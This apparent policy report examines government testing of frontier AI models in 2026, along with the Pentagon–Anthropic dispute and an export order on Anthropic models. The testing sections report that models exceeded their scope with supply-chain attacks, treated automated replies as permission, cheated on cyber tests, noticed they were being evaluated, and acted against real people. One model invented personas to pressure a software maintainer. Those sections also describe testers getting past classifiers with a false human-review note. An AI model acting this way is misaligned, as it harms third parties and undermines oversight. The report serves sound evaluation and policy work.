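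Reports differ on how often OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the attack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives two finishes in ten attempts. Tech Jacks Solutions later gave three but could not check the number against the institute's page. The difference hardly matters, because ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely. If two models each had a 45% chance of finishing any attempt, their scores over ten attempts would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. According to UK AISI and CAISI, four publicly released closed models had finished the attack by July, the best of them in six and seven attempts out of ten.

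The Last Ones was easier to attack than a real network because its builders had built a route through it, nobody was defending it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them.

### A network with no planted route

UK AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive research, with separate systems for the office, administrators and researchers, and software that monitors for attacks. The models had no login and had to take control of the research systems.

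The institute published the results on 1 December. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

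A set-up error made the task easier by letting the models pretend to be machines already inside the network, so they skipped the stage of breaking in. The researchers had also turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation, and no human security team was on duty. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private company Irregular, reports that the model did not succeed against any fully hardened target in the company's tests.

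Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still thought the result serious enough to tell organisations to fix vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", in the words of Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). But OpenAI had put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale two weeks earlier, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Although UK AISI had tested a pre-release version, this gave most organisations no head start. For them, A in the formula for months of exposure was about minus half a month.

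### What each degree of access can show

In 2024, Kembery and colleagues urged evaluators to repeat tests with different levels of access to find out what each level allows. Tests since then have provided part of the answer.

An evaluator using the ordinary interface learns what a customer can get. If the model writes a working attack, the danger is clear, but if it refuses, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model is unable to write one or its safeguards are preventing it.

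Testers can find out only if the developer switches off the safeguards. These include classifiers, separate programs that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. UK AISI ran the attack tests on the Astra models this way. The results show what a thief could do with the weights, or what a customer could do after getting round the safeguards, but not how hard the safeguards are to get round, which the institute measures separately. It found a way round every system it had tested, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government release of December 2025. However, the time its testers needed to find a general method rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

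Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. An evaluator who can read it may notice that a model failed on purpose or suspected a test, although the written reasoning can leave things out. Evaluators can also check for hidden ability by fine-tuning the model (training a finished model further), because a little training on correct answers may bring the ability out.

Evaluators who hold a model's weights can examine its internal workings and remove its safeguards themselves. They can also find out whether a safeguard survives further training, which they could not learn just by querying the model. UK AISI reported in October 2026 that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models worked, but that further training might undo the effect.

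RUSI noted that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but does not define the term. A company could argue that the ordinary interface is appropriate, while an evaluator might want the safeguards off and the reasoning visible. The code could settle this by tying access to the claim under test. Evaluators would test a model without safeguards if the company claims it cannot help with a cyberattack, and with safeguards if the company claims that customers cannot get such help. RUSI also found that companies hesitate to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. A vague legal right could therefore give officials less access than a good voluntary agreement.

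### Attacks outside the limits of the test

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, UK AISI also gave it a security task in a simulation to see whether it would exceed its instructions by attacking software outside the task's scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that in 29.2% of runs it completed a supply-chain attack, which means putting harmful code into software that other people use. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra still did this occasionally after the researchers rewrote the instructions to name the only systems it could attack. It often asked for permission, and sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval.

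OpenAI reported almost the opposite. It said Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks. Both results could be right, since most coding tasks give a model no reason to attack anyone. But someone who read only OpenAI's account would not have known about the behaviour UK AISI found. The institute could not have run this test through public access, because Astra was not yet on sale and OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks.

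UK AISI considered "simulation awareness" the main limitation of its results. A model that notices it is in a simulation may behave better because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because nothing real is at stake, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 29.2%. In an experiment UK AISI described in April 2026, an agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff, even though its environment was isolated. In July the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability tests, which can make them look more skilled than they are.

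The finding had no visible effect on the release. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, and UK AISI published its results on 28 September. OpenAI did require stronger safeguards before the release, but its *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes this to the company's own rules, under which it had rated the model's cyber capability "Critical". Outsiders cannot tell whether UK AISI's tests influenced that rating.

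### Flaws that companies fixed

The clearest benefits of access come from tests of safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described flaws that government testers had found in their products.

A tester at CAISI, the US centre, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which uses a browser and other software on a customer's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on websites where the customer was logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Early access had helped CAISI understand the system, but CAISI attacked the released version, as a skilled customer could have done.

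UK AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse depended more on privileged access. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of the safeguards and let it read the reasoning of the programs that monitored the model. The institute sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

Anthropic gave both institutes prototypes of its classifiers and their scores for each message. The testers found that they could get a dangerous request past the classifier with a false note that a human had already reviewed the text. They also encoded harmful conversations in a way the classifiers missed, and Anthropic responded by redesigning the system instead of just blocking that one method. A subscriber might have found either weakness by trial and error, but the testers could see from the scores how close each attempt had come, so they could improve their attacks much faster.

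These are the companies' own accounts, and a company is more likely to describe a flaw it fixed than one it left alone. Private testers can also do much of this work. Tests for nuclear weapons risks are different because some of the knowledge they require is classified. The US nuclear security agency began testing Claude in 2024 and later helped Anthropic build a classifier for dangerous nuclear questions. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. This is the strongest argument for giving access to governments rather than only to private testers, but outsiders cannot check whether the classifier flags the right questions.

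### Chinese models

CAISI could evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro without anyone's permission because the developer had published the weights. It estimated how far the model lagged and found that it cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable US model, on five of seven benchmarks. A university could have done this too. CAISI's main contribution was its unpublished tests, such as PortBench, in which a model rewrites programs in other programming languages. DeepSeek's model scored 44% on PortBench and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. In an earlier report on a Moonshot model, CAISI also gave models a "CCP alignment score", a political measure that requires only the model's answers.

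The British and American institutes' joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 was partly a test of a public product, because the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the best US models averaged 28.5 steps. The institutes also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best US models did so for about 20 of the flaws. The institutes had to switch off the American models' safeguards to get the US figures. A government without access to its own companies' models could still test a rival's, but it would struggle to judge how far behind the rival was.

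| Test | Could an outsider have run it on the public product? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | No, only selected partners had the model | UK AISI built harder tests; Anthropic had already limited the release |
| GPT-6 Astra's attacks outside its limits | No, the model was unreleased and its classifiers were off | Release went ahead, with safeguards that OpenAI's own rules required |
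| Astra models on Zero Energy | No, the safeguards were off | Public advice to repair systems faster |
| ChatGPT Agent | Mostly yes | A fix within one business day |
| Anthropic's classifiers | Partly, but without the prototypes or scores | Patches and a redesign |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | A published comparison |
| Kimi K3 | Yes, except for the comparison with US models | A published comparison, four days before the weights were due |

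Neither institute appears to have published a case in which its findings delayed a release. The companies gave access to their closed models voluntarily, so these tests are evidence that access is useful, but not that a legal guarantee would have produced more of it. A guarantee would matter most if a company refused to take part, sent its model too late for proper testing, or offered only the ordinary interface when officials needed more access.

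### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 UK AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks. It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, and it left the internet connected so that the models could download tools as a real attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that models took actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

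In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed harmful code for a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Mythos 5 also left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another company's agent had left in public. The institute's security staff noticed suspicious traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within an hour. They found no evidence of lasting harm, but the institute admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

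The models had no explicit instructions about what they could do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the task also made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules, though Mythos 5 sometimes broke the rules even when it had what it needed. UK AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider this quickly enough as models improved.

Privileged access made this incident more dangerous because ordinary customers cannot turn the classifiers off. Private testers face the same problem. At Irregular, a made-up target had the same name as a real website, a mistake left the test connected to the internet, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site.

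This time the response was extensive. UK AISI began restricting internet access and building monitors that can stop a test in progress, and it kept the internet off for Zero Energy. OpenAI promised to review how it handles outside testers' requests for weaker safeguards. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for such incidents on 16 October, advising testers to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. The safer tests are less realistic, because real attackers have internet access.

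### Time, staff and secrecy

Better models take longer to test. GPT-6 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was 42.6 hours, so 12 runs one after another would take about three weeks, most of the 30 days that the US order allows. Testers can run them side by side, but people still have to read what the models did. Results also depend on computing power. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens. UK AISI has found more generally that higher limits reveal more ability, so a hurried test is likely to make a model look safer than it is.

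The US centre is poorly placed to do this work. It has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and has no permanent director, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that this arrangement will lead the centre to soften its findings to suit industry, while others hope it will bring more money and influence.

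CAISSI still publishes some material. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on its draft testing guidance on 24 November, but such guidance does not show how a particular model performed. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its results, and the NSA's benchmark under the June order is classified. The public therefore depends heavily on Britain for government test results on American models.

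UK AISI disclosed the error that let the models start inside Zero Energy, so readers can give the result less weight. Nobody outside the government could make that adjustment for an error in a classified test.

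## A case report: the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" of Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. By early 2026, Claude was one of the few AI models available for classified work, through Amazon's top-secret cloud and the software company Palantir, according to *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026).

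Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, contains most of the undisputed facts. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic had received a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the department.

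The department's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and analysis of foreign intelligence. They still excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement. Both exclusions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not directly see how the department used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

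### From negotiation to ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform. It told Anthropic to replace the usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two exclusions. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract, so any concession to Anthropic would have been an exception to a general policy.

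The two sides dispute what was said in some conversations. Michael reportedly asked in December whether Anthropic would refuse to help if missiles were flying towards the United States. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei said the Pentagon should check with the company during the attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said all its draft terms had allowed missile defence. Albergotti also reported that an Anthropic employee had asked Palantir about Claude's role in the January raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. A Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon, but Anthropic denies expressing any concern.

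Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an undisputed account in Lin's order, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the Act is for companies whose products the country needs.

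Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. AP reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, repeated the deadline that day but mentioned only the supply-chain designation. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military.

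### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how to fight. Congress, the courts and the chain of command already limit what the armed forces may do. If each supplier added its own limits, a commander might have to remember several sets of rules and guess how each company would interpret a borderline case. A Pentagon official told Albergotti that "you can't lead tactical ops by exception". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a similar argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of software a mission depends on.

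Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer knows its product's faults and may decline to sell it for a use it considers unsafe. Amodei told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He did not claim a say in individual operations, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

According to the radio station WFMD, Parnell also said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic had excluded both uses. His statement makes the exclusions look harmless, but also unnecessary if the law already forbids the conduct.

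The law leaves a gap on surveillance because agencies can buy personal data from brokers. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that using AI to analyse this data could amount to mass surveillance. "All lawful uses" would permit such analysis, while Anthropic's exclusion might not. The limits on autonomous weapons come largely from a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the department can rewrite it.

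Anthropic was therefore asking for something the law did not already guarantee. This supports its claim that the exclusions mattered, but it also supports the Pentagon's complaint that a company was making rules Congress had not made.

### Could the Defense Production Act have compelled Anthropic?

A priority order under the Defense Production Act for Claude Gov on its existing terms would have been easy to defend but useless, because the department already had the model on those terms.

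It is less clear whether the Act covers an order for the same model without the two exclusions. Section 101 lets the President require a company to accept an order it is "capable" of performing, and Anthropic could have delivered the same software under a different contract. The section also lets him allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for national defence. The government could read those words as a power to set terms of use, although the allocation power has been largely untested since the Korean War, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.

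Anthropic could have argued that the exclusions were among its usual terms of sale, which a buyer has to meet. The Act's rules also forbid suppliers from giving government orders worse terms than comparable private orders, but Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were more generous than its terms for private customers. The government could have replied that "terms of sale" means things like price and delivery, and that a steel company cannot normally tell the army how to use the steel it buys.

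Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that the government had never used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service, or to make it produce something it considered unsafe. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic refuses Pentagon demand to loosen military AI restrictions*, also called the move unprecedented. An unprecedented order can still be lawful, especially under a statute this broad, but neither side had a past case to rely on. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said the government might try to overrule a refusal, and that he expected a lawsuit if it did.

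An order to retrain Claude to refuse fewer requests would have been the hardest to defend. The Mondaq analysis argues that a model without its safety training is a fundamentally different system whose behaviour is hard to predict. That would help Anthropic claim that it did not supply such a product. The government's best reply is that Anthropic had already adapted a model for customers with different needs when it made Claude Gov, although it did so by agreement.

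Compulsory retraining would also raise constitutional questions. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. If the Defense Production Act does not cover retraining, the President probably could not order it just by citing military need. A company might argue that the values it trains into a model are a form of speech, but that claim is less certain.

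The Act's text therefore gives the government an arguable case for changing the terms and a weaker one for changing the model. No court has ruled on either. Lin mentioned Hegseth's threat only as evidence of motive, since a department that really feared sabotage by Anthropic would be unlikely to have tried to force the company to keep supplying it.

### Two designations, two rulings

The department designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, and the company challenged each in a different court.

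| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What the person might do | Sabotage or maliciously subvert a system | Sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

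The courts also disagreed about interim relief. Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during the U.S. war with Iran.

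In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The government's entire explanation was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures it was meant to justify. Officials had dropped their main claim, that Anthropic could get into its models through a back door after the military installed them. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. Their remaining argument was that they could not trust a company that criticised them in the press. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and applied a law about adversaries too broadly. She accepted that the department could choose a different supplier.

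The D.C. Circuit majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, applied a broader law. They took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, the government did not have to show malice. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as writing that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Katsas also cited the danger of an "overly constrained" model shutting down during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

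The majority relied on Anthropic's training of the model, the company's theoretical ability to send updates, and past refusals. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial model, which declined some of its requests. The refusals are reasonable evidence that a model may fail when needed, but any supplier's model can fail in this way.

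Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The words before "otherwise manipulate" describe sabotage and malicious changes, which suggests that Congress was thinking of hidden interference. The majority's reading is hard to limit, because almost every software company controls how its product works and can update it. CCIA, a trade association, objected to the ruling's breadth in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

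The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, and the two rulings are compatible as interpretations of different laws. They are harder to reconcile on motive. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its opinions, while the majority found that the department had excluded the company for refusing its contract terms. The appeals ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government or require the company to provide Claude for all lawful uses.

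Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). On 20 November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The request was still pending that day, and the two sides had not announced a settlement.

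### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. The Mondaq analysis concludes that the Pentagon accepted the same terms from OpenAI that it had punished Anthropic for seeking.

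The contract wording makes this doubtful. The part OpenAI published allows use "for all lawful purposes", subject to the law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. Anthropic wanted its two exclusions to apply even to lawful uses. OpenAI says its signed agreement bans mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Whether these bans forbid anything the government considers legal depends on the full text, which neither side has released.

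The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers obtained through a public records lawsuit. The papers show that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed similar agreements in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for purposes that included "warfighting".

| Company | Position on classified use in 2026 | What the released papers add |
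|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused to drop its two exclusions | The 2025 prototype agreement |
| OpenAI | Accepted "all lawful purposes", with stated bans | Company engineers work alongside military staff; a "System Oversight" section is wholly redacted |
| Google | Reportedly accepted "any lawful use" | No oversight section |
| xAI | Reportedly accepted "any lawful use" | No oversight section |

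The missing oversight sections are weak evidence that Google and xAI got less protection than OpenAI. The government had released OpenAI's contract for classified networks but not the equivalent documents from the others, so the comparison is between different stages of the deals. The reports about Google and xAI are also second-hand. The news site Claw Times, citing The Guardian, listed Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, among seven companies that had accepted "any lawful use".

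One OpenAI document describes models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says it was a draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the final agreement does not contain it. The Pentagon also denies that the phrase is in any active contract, but neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has produced the final text. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it may have an interest in the story, though the document came from the government. At the least, the document suggests that someone in the department wanted a model that refused less, in addition to looser terms.

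OpenAI's arrangement may be easier to check than Anthropic's was, because engineers who work with military staff may see how the staff use the model. Anthropic had clearer written exclusions but little way of knowing whether the department obeyed them. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in a US airstrike that killed schoolchildren in Iran, he said he did not know.

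### What the government lost

The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems, but required the company to keep supplying the model for up to six months. The military continued to use Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. By 20 November Michael was saying the department did not use Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also claimed that Anthropic's terms banned battlefield management and weapons development, a broader ban than the two exclusions in the court record.

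The Pentagon had demanded wider use of Claude and ended up with less. It also restricted its contractors, who might have used Claude to write or find flaws in software. How much the military lost depends on how much worse the replacements are at particular tasks, which outsiders cannot measure on classified work. The military has seven other suppliers, so it is unlikely to go without AI, but it can no longer switch to Claude for classified work when Claude is the best model available.

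The threat may still have improved the department's bargaining position with other companies, which could see what happened to Anthropic when it refused. The timing makes this hard to judge, because xAI had agreed to classified use before the designation and OpenAI was already negotiating. Anthropic survived the punishment. It claimed billions of dollars in lost business, but investors valued it at almost $2 trillion when it listed its shares in November.

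The dispute was about access to use Claude, so it is a poor guide to whether companies will let officials test their models or will answer questions about them. Neither of Anthropic's exclusions would have stopped a government tester from measuring what Claude could do. Michael described Mythos in May as a separate, government-wide matter, and Lin noted in August that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on that model in sensitive areas.

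The breakdown had some effect on the department's access to information, because the 2025 agreements also required the companies to brief it on how their models performed and what risks future models might bring. Anthropic's statements about its own products were also used against it. The appeals court majority cited the company's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that in November a Trump-aligned think tank used the company's warnings about frontier AI to argue against a rehearing. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to tell officials less about what their models refuse to do and why.

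## A case report: the June 2026 export order and the approved-partner releases that followed

In April 2026, while the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, the White House was asking Anthropic for more access to its newest model, Mythos Preview. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic had given it only to chosen organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. These organisations could then repair important software before attackers had anything similar. The White House called its 17 April meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

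By May, officials were considering a formal review of new models. Some wanted the government to see each model first but not to block its release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The executive order of 2 June largely followed that idea. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to halt a model that was already on sale.

### Eighteen days offline

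Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only Glasswing partners could use it. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that US officials, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of dangerous tasks. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who claimed that the government had also approved the release.

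Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a narrower weakness. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. Officials later complained that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

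At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It switched both models off for every customer that night.

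Two weeks of intensive talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a second letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that there were more than 100, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In his letter, quoted in Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for future models.

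The administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 but did not order it to. On 26 June, the company offered the model to a small group of "trusted partners". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

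| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public | Glasswing partners | Not yet released |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations | A small group of partners |
| 1–8 July | The public | Selected partners | A small group of partners |
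| From 9 July | The public | Selected partners | The public |

### The legal basis

Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. He did not explain how this might happen. Anthropic said on the day of the order that it had received only verbal evidence about the jailbreak.

The letter relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown analysed in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was the Export Control Reform Act's power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, which an export control expert told Reuters the department had never used. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS inform a company that an export needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries.

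The letter applied far beyond those countries, so a Canadian hospital needed a licence just as a Russian intelligence service did. Mayer Brown accepted that officials had reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, given what the models could reportedly do, but found no precedent for using section 744.22 against every foreign person.

It is also doubtful whether using a hosted model counts as an export. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not. Lutnick's letter instead treated access as a release of the model itself. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* points out that, under that reading, a foreign national's use of the model inside the United States could be a deemed export.

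Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the arguments for and against treating access to the model as an export. A customer sees the model's answers but never its weights or source code, and BIS wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not release it. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. But the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs in machine-readable form, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct their source code. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation should matter no more than the possibility of reconstructing source code.

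This comparison may understate how useful distillation is, since a rival can gain real ability without recovering any of the original weights. Still, concern about mass copying would justify limiting bulk use better than it would justify barring a foreign engineer from asking a single question. The order was easier to defend when applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff, some of whom worked directly with the weights.

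The law professor Alan Rozenshtein raised another possibility, that a model's individual answers could count as controlled technology. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he considered the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear. His theory would fit an order restricting particular dangerous answers, but Lutnick's letter covered both models regardless of what the customer asked.

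Four members of Congress, two from each party, also questioned the procedure, asking whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Export Control Reform Act sets for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve letters to single companies.

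Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Because Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, a court may never decide whether they were lawful.

A public rule would have avoided some of these problems. Mayer Brown suggest that BIS could use 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, and publish the technical features that make a model dangerous enough to need a licence. Every developer could then check its own model against them. The entry for model weights has been gone since November, so a private letter remains BIS's quickest way to restrict a particular model.

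### Why Americans lost access too

The order allowed Anthropic to keep serving US citizens and permanent residents in the United States, but the company had no reliable way to identify them in real time. For example, it could not serve a French engineer in Boston on a work visa but could serve a permanent resident in the same office.

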